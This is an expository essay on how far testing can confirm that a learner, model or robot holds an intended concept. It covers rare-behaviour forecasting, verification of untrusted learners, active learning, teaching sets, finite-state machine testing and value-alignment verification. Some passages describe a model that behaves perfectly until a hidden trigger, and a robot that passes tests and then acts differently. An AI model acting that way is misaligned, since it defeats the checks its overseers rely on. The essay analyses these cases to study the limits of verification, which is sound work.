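Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to predict how bad the worst query will be when a model receives far more queries than anyone tested. For each test query, they measured the probability p of the unwanted behaviour, which contains more information than a pass or a failure. Most queries have a tiny p, and a few have a larger one. They assumed that the highest values follow a regular pattern:

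log(1/n) = aψ + b, where ψ = −log(−log p)

Here p is the level that only one query in n reaches. They fitted a and b to the ten riskiest test queries, then used a larger n to estimate the risk of the worst query in a larger set.

Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to predict the worst of 90,000. Their forecasts about misuse, such as requests for instructions to make dangerous chemicals, came within a factor of ten of the true value 86 per cent of the time. Across their misuse tests, their method underestimated the worst query 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler statistical model. Most of these forecasts predicted the probability of one particular harmful sentence, because measuring all the ways to say something harmful takes much more computation. They also assume that test queries and later queries come from the same distribution, though they point out that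 real adversaries adapt.

The method can predict a failure that becomes gradually more probable across queries, because the riskiest test queries are near misses, where the failure is already somewhat probable. But a model that behaves perfectly until it meets a certain trigger, as a quadder adds correctly until a number reaches 57, may give failure the same tiny probability on every test query. The fitted line would then predict that the model is safe.

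Outsiders can also estimate rare behaviour without seeing a model's weights. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) breaks a rare event into less rare steps. Suppose a tenth of random prompts produce a long answer, and a tenth of those produce a very long one. The probability of a very long answer is then 1 in 100, and each step takes far fewer prompts to estimate than the final probability does. The method starts with random prompts, keeps those with the most extreme answers, makes small changes to them, and repeats. It needed as few as 200 evaluations to estimate how often models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, produce excessively long answers.

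But a mathematical procedure generates the random prompts as strings of word fragments, and few users would type anything like them. Eshra and colleagues say their probabilities are for comparing models under controlled conditions, not for estimating how often something will happen in use. The results also changed a lot when they generated the prompts differently. They note that OpenAI has a method that does imitate real use but loses precision when the behaviour is rare.

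All three methods require a behaviour that somebody has already described well enough for a program to recognise, so they don't help a teacher who has never thought of "multiples of 6". Even producing realistic examples of a known rare behaviour is still hard. In *PosteriorBench* (2026), a benchmark for methods that do this, no earlier training method beat the simple approach of sampling the model until the behaviour appears and then training a copy on those samples.

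### Checking an untrusted learner

Testing a concept can take much less data than learning it, which matters if someone else did the learning. *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning* (Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues, 2020) describes a client who pays a company to train a model. The company may have used poor data or may be lying. The client can draw some labelled cases of her own and question the company, but she doesn't want to repeat its work.

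If she knows that some concept in the class fits perfectly, she can easily check the company's concept by testing it on a few hundred random cases and accepting it if it makes almost no mistakes. The number of cases she needs depends on the error rate she will tolerate, not on how complicated the class is, whereas the company needs more data as the class's VC dimension grows.

Verification is harder when no concept in the class fits perfectly. Suppose the company's concept is wrong on 15 per cent of cases. That could be close to the lowest error rate possible with this class, or far above it. The client can't tell which by testing that concept alone, because she also needs evidence about all the concepts in the class that she hasn't seen.

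For some classes, the company can give her this evidence in a form she can check. Take the rules "every number from t upwards". Suppose 10 per cent of all cases are numbers below 40 with the label "belongs", and another 10 per cent are numbers above 60 with the label "does not belong". Each rule either gets all the low numbers wrong or starts below 40, in which case it includes every number above 60 and gets all of those wrong. Every rule in the class is therefore wrong on at least 10 per cent of cases. The company only has to point out the two groups, and the client can check their claimed sizes with a small sample.

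Goldwasser and colleagues extend this to rules that combine d such thresholds. Learning one takes a number of examples roughly proportional to d, but checking takes only about √d. With 10,000 thresholds, learning takes roughly 10,000 examples and checking roughly 100, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. They also construct a class of rules for which checking takes almost as many examples as learning.

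If the client accepts, then with high probability the concept's error rate is at most slightly above the best possible in the class (or slightly above twice the best, in the threshold result). This holds even if the company is dishonest and has unlimited computing power. But the guarantee covers only the average error over the distribution that the client's own cases came from, so a company could hide one wrong answer among a million cases and still pass.

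### Whether approximate is good enough

György and colleagues argue that approximate success is the wrong aim for systems that have to reason, because a deduction with one false step is worthless. The developer of a general-purpose system also doesn't know what distribution its users' questions will follow, so to be safe, they would need it to do well on every distribution. Since a distribution can put all its weight on a single case, the system would have to be right on every case, which is exact learning in Angluin's sense.

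They prove that random examples are a poor way to learn a concept exactly. If two concepts in the class differ with probability p on a random case, then with fewer than 1/(2p) examples any learner will fail to identify at least one concept in the class at least a quarter of the time. For the 32-bit comparison, that is about two billion examples. They also trained a small model to write out each step of a logic puzzle. It was right on every puzzle of the kind it had trained on and on 99.9 per cent of the other kind, where earlier networks' accuracy had fallen to chance. The model still isn't exact, though by most standards this is a great success.

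One objection is that engineering rarely demands exactness. Even the aircraft standard allows one failure in a billion flights. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 recommends testing software on random inputs, with the caveat that this can hardly demonstrate extremely high reliability. György and colleagues consider a similar objection, that current methods may gradually remove the embarrassing mistakes until systems are reliable for all practical purposes. They grant that newer models often fix reported failures, but answer that even very unlikely mistakes become unacceptable once society gives these systems enough power for a mistake to be catastrophic.

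The reply seems right for most uses. A translation program that is wrong once in 10,000 sentences is useful, and nobody needs to know whether it matches the teacher's concept of a good translation. But engineers who accept a tiny failure rate for an aircraft can't infer that rate from passed tests alone. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, calls the levels of reliability that can be claimed with scientific justification "relatively modest". Johnson and Butler, in *Design for Validation*, advise designing life-critical systems from the start so that it is feasible to prove mathematically that they are correct. Developers who cite engineering practice to defend a trained network would need some comparable evidence about how it works inside.

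Exactness is also hard to confirm. György and colleagues acknowledge that even checking a system that compares two numbers might require testing every pair, about 18 billion billion tests for 32-bit numbers. They suggest formal verification and deliberate searches for failures instead, and add that exact learning is a useful goal for designers even when nobody can check whether a system has reached it. That may well be true, but it doesn't help a teacher who needs to know whether the learner's concept matches the intended one.

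## Passive and active learning

In *passive learning*, the learner takes whatever examples arrive. When two concepts disagree on only a few cases, it can take many random examples to find one of them. In *active learning*, the learner chooses the cases and the teacher labels them, so the learner can choose a case on which the concepts it is still considering disagree.

Suppose a learner has to identify a rule of the form "every number from t upwards", where t is between 1 and 1,000. The learner first asks whether 500 belongs. A yes means t is at most 500 and a no means it is at least 501, so 500 rules remain either way. Asking about the middle of the remaining range halves the number again each time, so ten questions leave a single rule. A learner that sees random numbers instead usually has to see both t and the number just below it, which takes about 1,500 draws on average.

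An approximate match takes fewer labels than an exact one, but the gap between passive and active learning remains. The table below is for a very long scale on which every position is equally likely. The passive learner sets its cut-off at the lowest number it has seen labelled as belonging to the concept, and its figures hold with 95 per cent confidence.

| Tolerated error rate | Random labels | Chosen questions |
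|---|---|---|
| 10% | about 30 | 4 |
| 1% | about 300 | 7 |
| 0.1% | about 3,000 | 10 |
| 0.01% | about 30,000 | 14 |

For each tenfold gain in precision, the passive learner needs ten times as many labels, while the active learner needs three or four more questions. Dasgupta starts from this example in *Coarse sample complexity bounds for active learning* and asks how often such a saving is possible.

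In the running example, a learner who has heard only that 12 belongs is considering the multiples of 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 12. It can ask whether 1, 2 and 3 belong, and the answers no, no and yes leave only "multiples of 3". (Asking about 4 and then 3 would also work.) The next examples the teacher chose left four concepts possible, but she can answer a question about 3 without ever having thought of "multiples of 6".

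### Where the gain disappears

Now suppose the class also contains, for each multiple of 3 up to 1,000, the rule "multiples of 3, except that one". If the teacher means plain "multiples of 3", a question about 9 rules out only "multiples of 3, except 9". The learner therefore needs 333 questions, one for each multiple, regardless of their order.

Jessica Taylor described this problem in 2016 in *Statistical learning theory and robust concept learning*. She expects it for learners whose hypotheses are computer programs, as in *Solomonoff induction*, an idealised method that weighs every program that could have produced the data and favours shorter ones. For almost any rule, there is a slightly longer program that follows it in every case but one. Taylor suggests that a learner might prefer the plain rule because its description is shorter, but she doesn't know whether this works. If it does,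 the learner succeeds because of its bias toward short descriptions rather than the questions it asks.

Angluin proved a similar result in 1988. If the concept consists of one secret string of 20 zeros and ones, finding it by asking "is it this one?" takes 1,048,575 questions in the worst case, because every "no" rules out only one string.

Some concepts in a class can be harder than others to find by asking questions. For example, a class might consist of the intervals "every number from a to b" between 1 and 1,000. If the intended interval covers 200 numbers, a learner that asks about random numbers finds a member after about five questions, and can then locate the two ends with at most ten questions each. If the interval contains a single number, the learner may need hundreds of questions to find it. One positive example from the teacher makes the search for a first member unnecessary,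 so combining passive and active learning can reduce the number of questions.

Unusual cases can help as well. In one of Dasgupta's constructions, the hard concepts differ on only a small fraction of the ordinary cases, but each concept divides a second, very rare kind of case in half. A learner that asks about the rare cases first quickly finds out where to look among the ordinary ones, though it may have to search an enormous pool of unlabelled cases to find any rare ones. According to *Minimax Analysis of Active Learning*, much of the research describes special conditions, such as restrictions on how the cases are distributed, under which active learning needs far fewer labels.

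Hard classes seem hard partly because the learner is expected to prove that its answer is good. In *The True Sample Complexity of Active Learning*, Balcan, Hanneke and Wortman distinguish the number of labels needed to find a good concept from the number needed to find one and verify that it is good. Suppose the intended concept contains no numbers. A learner that guesses that the concept is empty until it finds a member is right before it asks any questions. But it must ask at least one question in each of the 100 blocks of ten to be sure it hasn't missed an interval of ten or more numbers.

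Balcan and colleagues prove that, for any class with a finite VC dimension, some active learner finds a good concept with fewer labels than passive learning needs, once the tolerated error is small enough. For intervals, the saving is exponential. However, the learner can't always tell from those labels that its concept is good. In passive learning, finding a good concept and knowing that it is good often take about the same number of labels, so choosing questions well can widen the gap between the two.

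### Asking about a case and asking about the whole concept

All the questions so far are *membership queries*, in which the learner asks whether a case belongs to the concept. Angluin also studies *equivalence queries*, in which the learner proposes a whole concept and the teacher either says yes or gives a case where it is wrong. She calls a teacher who can answer both kinds "minimally adequate".

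An equivalence query would have exposed the learner's mistake in the opening story immediately. The learner proposes "multiples of 6", and the teacher replies that 9 is missing. Equivalence queries also solve the problem of exceptions. If the learner proposes "multiples of 3" and the teacher means "multiples of 3, except 300", the only counterexample she can give is 300.

To answer an equivalence query, the teacher has to compare the learner's whole concept with her own, which is the judgement in doubt. She can do this in her head if the learner states its concept as briefly as "multiples of 6". If the concept is a neural network with a billion weights, she can't honestly say yes. Angluin thinks it may be unreasonable to expect even an expert in the subject to answer equivalence queries correctly.

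Her practical substitute is a random test. The learner draws labelled cases and compares them with its proposal. Any disagreement serves as the counterexample, and if there is none, the learner proceeds as if the teacher had said yes. For the learner's i-th proposal, the test needs

(1/ε) × (ln(1/δ) + i × ln 2)

cases. With ε at 0.01 and δ at 0.05, that makes 369 for the first proposal and about 69 more for each later one. The number grows because every new proposal is another chance for a bad concept to pass by luck. A learner that passes has an approximate match with high probability, and nothing stronger.

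Membership queries can be hard to pose in practice. In Angluin's example, an expert could classify X-rays of possible tumours, but the learner would have to produce a realistic X-ray with exactly the features it wants to ask about.

### Noticing that two ideas fit

In an old machine learning story, researchers trained a neural network to pick out photographs with tanks in them. It did very well, but somebody later noticed that the tank pictures came from sunny days and the others from cloudy days, so the network had learned to tell bright pictures from dark ones.

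The story probably never happened, according to the investigation *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*. The online post *Detecting Tanks* quotes a 1992 version that already calls it a "legend", and the details vary, with some versions having the network tell Soviet tanks from American ones. Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues report a less famous but better-sourced case in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. The computer scientist Tom Dietterich told them about a classifier in his own laboratory that sorted microscope slides by type of bug with remarkable accuracy. It could do so using the size of the bubbles in the slides, which differed from day to day, because people had prepared the types on different days.

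The tank fable is a useful test for a learner that asks questions, whether or not anyone ever trained the network. Arbital's *Identifying ambiguous inductions* describes a hypothetical learner that has settled on brightness as its concept. To find the exact boundary, it shows the user patterns of random pixels at medium brightness. The user doesn't know what the patterns are for, sees no tank in any of them, and labels each one "not a tank". The learner concludes that a picture has to be very bright to count as a tank. Its questions were sensible ways to find the boundary of its concept, and the user answered them truthfully, but the answers only refined the wrong concept.

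A person looking at the same photographs might notice that "tanks", "sunny days" and "bright pictures" all fit, and ask which one the teacher meant. The label on one sunny picture without a tank would separate "tanks" from the other two. Arbital suggests ways a program might notice that more than one concept fits. It could block the concept it has learned and see whether training finds a different one that also fits. Or it could generate new examples of its concept and check whether they differ systematically from the teacher's. In the fable, most of the generated pictures would be bright and have no tank, while every positive example from the teacher contains one.

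A comment on the Arbital page argues that a fairly sophisticated learner could already predict what a person would say about a strange new picture, so the remaining problem is to make it care enough to ask. The reply is that a system still learning what a "user" is, and what users want, can't be assumed to have that ability.

In a 2016 research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Taylor and colleagues call the general problem *inductive ambiguity identification*. A system should detect cases where its training data don't settle the right classification, and alert its operators. An active learner with a rich enough hypothesis class does this naturally. If its hypotheses include both "American tank" and "dark picture", it will look for an American tank on a sunny day. A system that tracks only brightness can be uncertain only about the exact level. Bayesian classifiers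 have the same limitation, because they can be uncertain about the role of light only if one of their variables represents it.

### Learners that may say "I don't know"

In 2008, Lihong Li, Michael Littman and Thomas Walsh proposed KWIK ("knows what it knows") learning, which allows the learner to decline to answer. The learner classifies a case only if all the concepts that are still plausible agree on the label. Otherwise it outputs "I don't know", and a person supplies the label.

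Once the teacher has said that 12, 18 and 30 belong to the concept and 10 does not, the remaining candidates are the multiples of 3 and the multiples of 6. A KWIK learner accepts 24 and rejects 25, because 24 belongs to both concepts and 25 to neither. For 9, it outputs "I don't know", and the teacher's answer leaves one concept. Each such answer removes at least one concept, so a learner that starts with 100 concepts outputs "I don't know" at most 99 times and never makes a mistake. The majority-vote learner from online learning always makes a prediction, and it makes up to six mistakes with the same 100 concepts.

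Exceptions are as much a problem for this method as for any other. If the class contains "multiples of 3, except x" for each x, the learner has to ask about nearly every multiple it meets. If the class contains "multiples of 3" and every version of that rule with an upper limit, and the teacher means the plain rule, the learner will say "I don't know" at every multiple larger than any it has seen.

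The guarantee also depends on the intended concept being in the class. Taylor and colleagues call this a strong assumption and note that efficient KWIK methods existed only for simple classes, such as small finite ones. A later variant tolerates some violations of the assumption, but the number of labels it needs can grow exponentially with the number of features, even for linear rules.

A related method, *conformal prediction*, gives a set of possible labels for each case and guarantees that the set contains the right one about 95 per cent of the time. Ambiguous cases usually get several labels. The method assumes that the order in which cases arrive carries no information, which is close to assuming that they all come from one distribution. Taylor and colleagues add that 95 per cent is not enough if a single error could do great harm.

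### What the teacher gains

Questions help the learner rule out wrong concepts and, less directly, help the teacher notice problems with her examples. If the learner asks whether 9 belongs, the teacher finds out that it is considering a rule that excludes 9, and she may see for the first time how her examples could mislead. Similarly, someone training a classifier who receives a picture of a sunny, empty field with the question "is this one?" learns that the training data may not distinguish the intended object from its setting.

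The teacher learns much less when the learner stops asking questions. Suppose she means "multiples of 3 below 1,000" and the learner's class contains only the multiples of k. The learner asks about 3 and 1, is told yes and no, and has one concept left, so it stops asking. It will then accept 3,000, which the teacher meant to exclude, but to her it looks the same as a learner that has found the right concept. Taylor grants in a comment under her post that active learning works very badly if the class lacks the intended concept. If the class does contain it, and the learner never rules it out by mistake, Taylor expects the learner either to find the concept or to report that it is uncertain.

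The number 3,000 would reveal the problem, because the learner's only remaining concept misclassifies it. A case that every remaining concept misclassifies proves that the concept class is too small, and a learner that receives one can move to a richer class. But this learner has no uncertainty left to guide it to such a case, so someone else has to supply one.

Achille and Soatto arrive at a similar split between learner and onlooker. Their active learner controls its sensors. A camera that can move will look behind an obstacle, while a fixed camera may never see what is there. They compare this to a game of twenty questions. Somebody who merely listened to the answers to every possible question, in alphabetical order, would eventually get the same information as the player, but only after a very long time. (Control doesn't always help. In their simplified model of sound, whatever the learner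 plays is just added to what it hears, so it gains nothing over a passive listener.)

They conclude that an active learner can tell physical objects apart after a finite time if the objects can be listed and differ in ways its sensors can detect. As with the impostor, an outside observer generally can't know when this has happened and has to rely on continuous validation.

But how much the observer can know depends on the list of candidates. A fixed number of digital observations has only finitely many possible outcomes, so it cannot distinguish infinitely many objects. If the list is finite, an observer who knows it and hears the answers can work out when only one candidate is left. A teacher who doesn't know which candidates the learner would consider has trouble doing this.

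### People who choose their own examples

People don't always ask the questions that would help them most. In a 1960 experiment, Peter Wason told 29 students that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a rule. They could propose other triples and hear whether these fitted too. The rule was "any three numbers in increasing order". Many students guessed a narrower rule, such as "going up by two", and tested it with triples like 8, 10, 12, which fitted both rules. Only 6 of the 29 named the right rule without first naming a wrong one. The triple 1, 2, 3 would have distinguished the two rules because it fits only the correct one, but a student has to doubt "going up by two" before trying it.

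In *Is it better to select or to receive?*, Markant and Gureckis (2014) tested whether choosing examples helps because the examples are better or because the person who chose them learns more from them. Participants learned to sort pictures of antennas by the channel each would receive. One group chose which antennas to ask about, a second saw antennas that the experimenters supplied, and each person in a third, "yoked" group saw the sequence that one of the choosers had selected.

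Choosing antennas helped learners when a single feature decided the channel, but not when the rule combined two features. On the single-feature rule, the yoked learners did worse than the choosers, although they saw the same examples in the same order. Markant and Gureckis's explanation is that a chooser picks an antenna to decide between the rules he or she is considering, and the same antenna may not distinguish between the rules someone else is considering. A teacher who gives one student the answers to a good student's questions therefore can't count on the same result.

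MacDonald and Frank, in *When does passive learning improve the effectiveness of active learning?*, replicated the advantage of active learning and then varied the order. People learned the concept better when they received examples before choosing their own than when they chose first. This is probably because the passive examples gave them a decent first idea to test, much as one positive example spares a learner the search for a small interval.

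In *Self-Directed Learning Favors Local, Rather Than Global, Uncertainty*, Markant, Settles and Gureckis found that participants preferred questions that distinguished between two possibilities to questions about a case that was uncertain across all of them. For example, someone considering six concepts of the form "multiples of n" would ask about a number that separates multiples of 3 from multiples of 6, even if another number would divide the six concepts more evenly.

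### Language models that question their users

A language model can write its own cases and put its questions in words, which removes Angluin's difficulty with the X-rays. In 2023, Belinda Li and colleagues had GPT-4 interview people for a few minutes about what they wanted in one of three tasks: recommending articles to them, judging when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, or deciding which email addresses a form should accept. Depending on the interview, the model asked open questions, asked yes-or-no questions, or made up borderline cases for the person to judge. A model then used the transcript to predict the person's decisions on new cases.

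The interviews often led to better predictions than prompts people wrote or examples they labelled. People also found the interviews less effort and said the questions raised points they hadn't thought of. This helps the user but makes a match harder to define. If someone first considers a starving thief's circumstances because of a question in the interview, the model may have helped form the concept it then predicts.

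Ordinary training gives models little reason to ask clarifying questions, because it rewards a good reply to the current message. Shirley Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a model called CollabLLM by rewarding its replies according to how a simulated conversation went afterwards. In a study with 201 people, satisfaction was 17.6 per cent higher than with the comparison models, and people spent 10.4 per cent less time. These figures measure how well the collaboration went, but not how often the model acted on a wrong idea of the task without asking.

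Li, Been Kim and Zi Wang directly tested how well models choose questions in *QuestBench* (2025). Each problem lacks one fact needed to solve it, and the model has to pick from a list the question that would supply it. The best models at the time did well on school mathematics but chose the right question for only 40 to 50 per cent of the logic and planning problems. Some could solve the complete version of a problem but not identify what was missing from the incomplete one. On the planning problems, the models also tended not to answer "not sure" even when the instructions allowed it. If such a model doesn't ask a question, its user can't assume that the request was clear.

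## When a finite set of questions can confirm a match

A learner that has stopped asking questions may still have the wrong concept. The teacher can check for certain if she knows every concept the learner could have, because she can then work out in advance which cases distinguish the intended concept from all the others.

A *teaching set* for a concept is a set of labelled examples that rules out every other concept in the hypothesis class. Shinohara and Miyano (1990), in *Teachability in Computational Learning*, call it a "key". Goldman and Kearns (1992), in *On the Complexity of Teaching*, arrived at the same idea independently and named a measure after it. The *teaching dimension* of a class is the number of examples the teacher needs for the hardest concept in it:

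teaching dimension of C = the maximum, over all concepts c in C, of the size of the smallest teaching set for c

A teaching set is also a complete test of whether the learner holds the intended concept. Suppose the teacher hides the labels, asks the learner about each case in the set, and gets only right answers. The learner holds some concept in the class, and the answers show that it agrees with every example in the set. Only the intended concept does that, so the learner holds it and will agree with the teacher on every case she did not ask about.

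A test can give this certainty only if its questions form a teaching set. Otherwise, some other concept in the class gives the same answers to all of them, and a learner with that concept would pass. Choosing each question based on earlier answers doesn't help, because the teacher can predict the answers of a learner with the right concept and might as well fix the questions beforehand. Similarly, Chen and colleagues prove that watching a learner's guesses doesn't reduce the number of examples needed to teach it, if the learner may pick any concept that still fits.

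Suppose each concept is the set of multiples of some positive whole number k. A teacher can confirm "multiples of 3" with two questions, by checking that the learner accepts 3 and rejects 1. "Multiples of 6" takes three, because the learner must accept 6 and reject both 2 and 3. In general, the teacher needs one question about k itself and one about k divided by each of its different prime factors. If k is at most 1,000, it has at most four such factors, so the teaching dimension is 5. If k has no upper limit, every concept still has a finite test, but no fixed number of questions is enough for all of them.

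Confirming a concept can take far fewer questions than finding it. A learner looking for the rule "every number from t upwards" between 1 and 1,000 needs up to ten questions, but a teacher who knows t needs to ask only about t and the number just below it. Goldman and Kearns work out how many questions the teacher needs for several classes of concepts. For rectangles on a grid, the teacher asks about two opposite corners and, next to each corner, the two points just outside the rectangle. These six questions are enough to confirm any one of the about 250 billion possible rectangles on a grid of 1,000 by 1,000 points.

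They also cover rules that join yes-or-no features with "and", like those of the program that learned which articles a user reads. Its five examples left two possible rules, "crime" and "crime and not local". Three well-chosen articles would have confirmed "crime". The program should accept an academic study of violin thefts in the user's town, which has all four features, and an article whose only feature is crime. It should reject an article with none of the four.

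Finding the smallest test can be hard even for a teacher who has a complete list of the concepts. Both papers show that the problem is equivalent to covering a collection of objects with as few sets as possible, for which nobody knows a fast general method. A simple shortcut is to keep picking the case that rules out the most remaining rivals, which gives a test larger than the smallest one by at most a logarithmic factor.

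### One exception

These short tests stop working if the learner may hold a rule with a single exception. For example, the class might contain the multiples of each k and also every concept of the form "multiples of 3, except x", where x is a multiple of 3. Any finite test for "multiples of 3" leaves out some multiple of 3, and a learner whose rule excludes only that multiple would pass. The learner had the same difficulty with such a class when asking its own questions, and the teacher has it despite knowing the right answer.

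If exceptions can occur only up to 1,000, a finite test can confirm plain "multiples of 3", but it has to include all 333 multiples up to 1,000 and one number that isn't a multiple of 3. The teacher can confirm "multiples of 3, except 300" with only two questions, because no other concept in the class includes 3 and excludes 300.

A class might contain each single number from 1 to 1,000 as a separate concept, plus the empty set. If the intended concept is the number 7 alone, one yes confirms it. If it is the empty set, the teacher needs a no for all 1,000 numbers. Goldman and Kearns point out that without the empty set, every concept in this class would take a single question. They prove that in any class whose hardest concept needs a separate question for each rival, removing one concept lowers the teaching dimension to 1.

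The learner's concept matches the teacher's when the set of cases on which they disagree is empty. One wrong answer rules out a match. But if the learner could be wrong on just one case, and it could be any of them, the teacher can confirm a match only by checking every case.

Classes like this are easy to learn approximately. Their VC dimension is 1, so a modest number of random examples gives a low error rate. Shinohara and Miyano describe a similar class of strings of zeros and ones. The class is learnable in Valiant's sense, but confirming its smallest concept takes 2,097,150 questions if the strings have up to 20 digits. They suggest that random examples are more valuable here than any reasonable number of examples chosen by a teacher. But their comparison requires an exact match from the chosen examples and only a low error rate from the random ones.

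### Machines with a known number of states

Edward Moore studied the same problem for machines in *Gedanken-Experiments on Sequential Machines* (1956), asking what an experimenter can learn about a machine by feeding it inputs and watching its outputs. Each machine has a finite number of internal states, and inputs move it from one state to another. Moore proved that for any such machine and any finite experiment on it, some different machine would have given the same results. But if the experimenter knows a limit on the number of states, and knows that the machine can get from any state to any other, a finite experiment can identify it. That experiment may have to be extremely long, because the machine could, like a combination lock, do something unusual only after one particular sequence of inputs.

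Tsun Chow turned this into a practical method in *Testing Software Design Modeled by Finite-State Machines* (1978). The tester has a design with n states and wants to know whether a program behaves exactly like it. She can restart the program, and she assumes it has at most m states.

"Multiples of 3" works well as an illustration. A machine can read a number one digit at a time, from left to right, and remember only the remainder when it divides what it has read so far by 3. It therefore has three states, for remainders 0, 1 and 2. After each digit it says yes if the remainder is 0. (Before the first digit its verdict is also yes, because it counts as having read zero.)

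Suppose the teacher knows that the learner is a machine with at most three states. She first shows that it has exactly three. She records its verdict at the start, after the digit 1 and after the digit 2, each time adding its verdict after one more 1. A correct learner gives the pairs yes–no, no–no and no–yes. Since these pairs all differ, the machine must have been in three different states, and it has no others.

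She then checks where each of the ten digits leads from each state. For example, she restarts the machine, enters 2 and then 7, and notes the verdict, then enters 1 and notes the next verdict. From these two verdicts, she can tell which of the three states the 7 led to. If all 30 moves are right, the learner matches the intended machine from every state on every digit, so it will be right even about numbers with a thousand digits. The whole test consists of 59 verdicts on numbers of at most three digits.

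If the learner may have more than three states, the teacher may not have found them all. To reach any hidden states, she has to insert every possible sequence of extra digits before the final checks, with one extra digit for each additional state the learner might have.

| States the learner may have | Verdicts in a complete test |
|---|---|
| 3 | 59 |
| 4 | 591 |
| 5 | 5,911 |
| 6 | 59,111 |
| 10 | about 590 million |

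In general, Chow's method needs at most n² × k^(m − n + 1) sequences, where k is the number of different inputs. The number of questions therefore grows exponentially with the number of states the tester allows beyond those in the design.

A machine for "multiples of 3, except 300,000" has ten states, because it needs seven more to recognize that exact series of digits. It would pass the test with 59,111 verdicts, and a teacher who had assumed at most six states would wrongly conclude that it matched. She couldn't tell from the answers that her assumption was wrong, so the limit on the number of states has to come from another source, such as the size of the machine's memory.

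Goldman and Kearns notice the same thing about rules that offer alternatives, such as "local crime, or music". Their short teaching sets for a class of such rules work only if the learner knows how many alternatives the rule has, because examples can force the learner to add an alternative but no examples can stop it from adding too many.

Elaine Weyuker made the link between testing and learning explicit in *Assessing Test Data Adequacy through Program Inference* (1983). She proposed calling a set of tests adequate if a procedure that infers programs from examples, given only the tests and their results, would produce a program equivalent to both the one being tested and its specification. Tests are then good enough to check a program if the procedure could learn the program from them. Whether they are adequate therefore depends on the procedure's bias. Suppose the program really does compute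 "multiples of 3". The questions about 3 and 1 are adequate if the procedure can infer only programs of the form "multiples of k", but not if it might infer "multiples of 3, except 300,000" from the same two answers. To apply the definition, the tester also has to establish that the inferred program is equivalent to the one being tested, and the two answers alone can't show that.

### A driving test for a robot's values

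Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020), in *Value Alignment Verification*, look for a short test of whether a robot's behaviour fits what a person wants. They describe the person's values with a *reward function*, which gives every situation a score. The robot is exactly aligned if its behaviour earns the highest possible total score under that function from every starting situation.

The robot needn't have the same reward function as the person, since a robot that doubles all the person's scores would act the same way. But it isn't enough for the right behaviour to be one of the best options by the robot's own scores. A robot that scores everything zero is indifferent between all actions, so it might behave well in a test and do anything later.

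The exact test relies on strong assumptions. The robot must be rational, meaning that it only ever takes actions that are best by its own reward function. Both reward functions must also be weighted sums of the same known features:

R(s) = w · φ(s)

Here φ(s) lists the features of situation s, such as the colour of the square the robot is standing on, and the weights w state how much each feature counts. The tester takes every situation s, every action a that is best by the person's scores and every action b that isn't, and requires that

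w′ · (Φ(s, a) − Φ(s, b)) > 0

where w′ are the robot's weights. Φ(s, a) is the amount of each feature the robot can expect to collect if it takes action a and then continues in the way the person would want, with later amounts counting for less. If all these inequalities hold, the person's best actions are also strictly best for the robot in every situation, so a rational robot will take them.

Many of the inequalities follow from others, and the tester can drop those. In one example, a robot moves around an island on a grid. The goal is a green square worth 50 points, each white square is worth -1, and each blue square, which stands for water, is worth -50. Only two questions remain, each asking which of two routes the robot prefers. One checks that it would rather go to the goal than visit more white squares, and the other checks that it would rather cross white squares than water. A robot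 that meets the assumptions and answers both correctly will behave correctly from every square on the island.

In experiments on randomly generated grids, this kind of test made no mistakes, whether the tester asked for the robot's weights or for its preferences between routes. Brown and colleagues then tried a simulated driving task, where people can't easily write down their reward function. They asked a simulated person to compare pairs of routes and built tests from the answers. The best tests were 100 per cent accurate, and one used only six of the 100 comparisons. "Accurate" here means that the test correctly predicted whether a reward function would agree with the simulated person on a much longer list of comparisons, not that a car drove well everywhere.

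A pilot study with real preferences, which the researchers supplied themselves, scored 72 per cent. Guessing would have scored about 50, because they had aimed for a roughly even mix of aligned and misaligned reward functions. They classed a function as aligned if a route it produced seemed reasonable. They call this "unjustified", because a function that gives one sensible route could still go wrong in situations that the route never reaches.

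The guarantee disappears if the tester can only watch what the robot does. Brown and colleagues prove that no finite number of observed actions can then establish exact alignment, even with finitely many situations and actions. Their proof uses a robot that acts at random, which may happen to choose well every time it is watched. If a robot always does the same thing in the same situation, the tester could check every situation once. But *Aligning Robot Navigation Behaviors with Human Intentions and Preferences* (2024), a dissertation, points out that tasks such as driving have far too many situations for this. Practical tests instead check what the robot would do in a few revealing situations. In the grid experiments, each of these tests sometimes passed a misaligned robot.

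The assumption about shared features is just as important. Suppose the island robot's reward function also penalizes squares next to a wall, a feature the person's reward function lacks. The robot could answer both questions correctly and then avoid walking along a wall to the goal. Brown and colleagues consider this their biggest assumption. They reply that features can be complicated, that a neural network can learn them, and that other methods let a robot detect when its features don't explain what a person tells it. These methods may make the assumption more plausible in a particular case, but asking the two questions doesn't test it.

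One of their results applies without known features if the tester can build artificial environments and see everything the rational robot would do in them. Suppose the person's scores run from 0 for the worst situation to 1 for the best, and one situation scores 0.7. The robot can stay there or accept a gamble between the best situation and the worst. If it stays when the chance of the best is 69 per cent and gambles when the chance is 71 per cent, its own score for the situation must be between 0.69 and 0.71. In every situation, one environment offers the slightly worse gamble and a second offers the slightly better one. Together they confirm approximate alignment in every environment with the same situations and scores. Brown and colleagues count this as two queries, but each query reveals the robot's choices in every situation, so with a million situations the tester must inspect about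 two million choices.

In later work, Tu Trinh, Haoyu Chen and Daniel Brown (2022) had the robot do the checking. It estimates from a person's demonstrations how much worse its behaviour might be than the best possible, and uses the estimate to decide whether it has enough demonstrations. The method also requires assumptions about which reward functions are possible.

### Why large networks have no such test

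To use a complete test, a teacher has to know in advance that the learner's concept belongs to a class she can describe, and that the learner will use the same concept after the test as during it. A test can sometimes show that she was wrong about the class. For instance, a learner that accepts 3 but rejects 6 can't hold any rule of the form "multiples of k". But a learner whose concept is outside the class can also give all the right answers, so passing doesn't confirm that she was right about the class.

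For a neural network, the class is known in one sense. A network with a billion 16-bit weights can compute at most 2^(16 billion) different functions. Since that number is finite, a complete test exists with at most one question for each rival function, but this limit is far too large to be useful.

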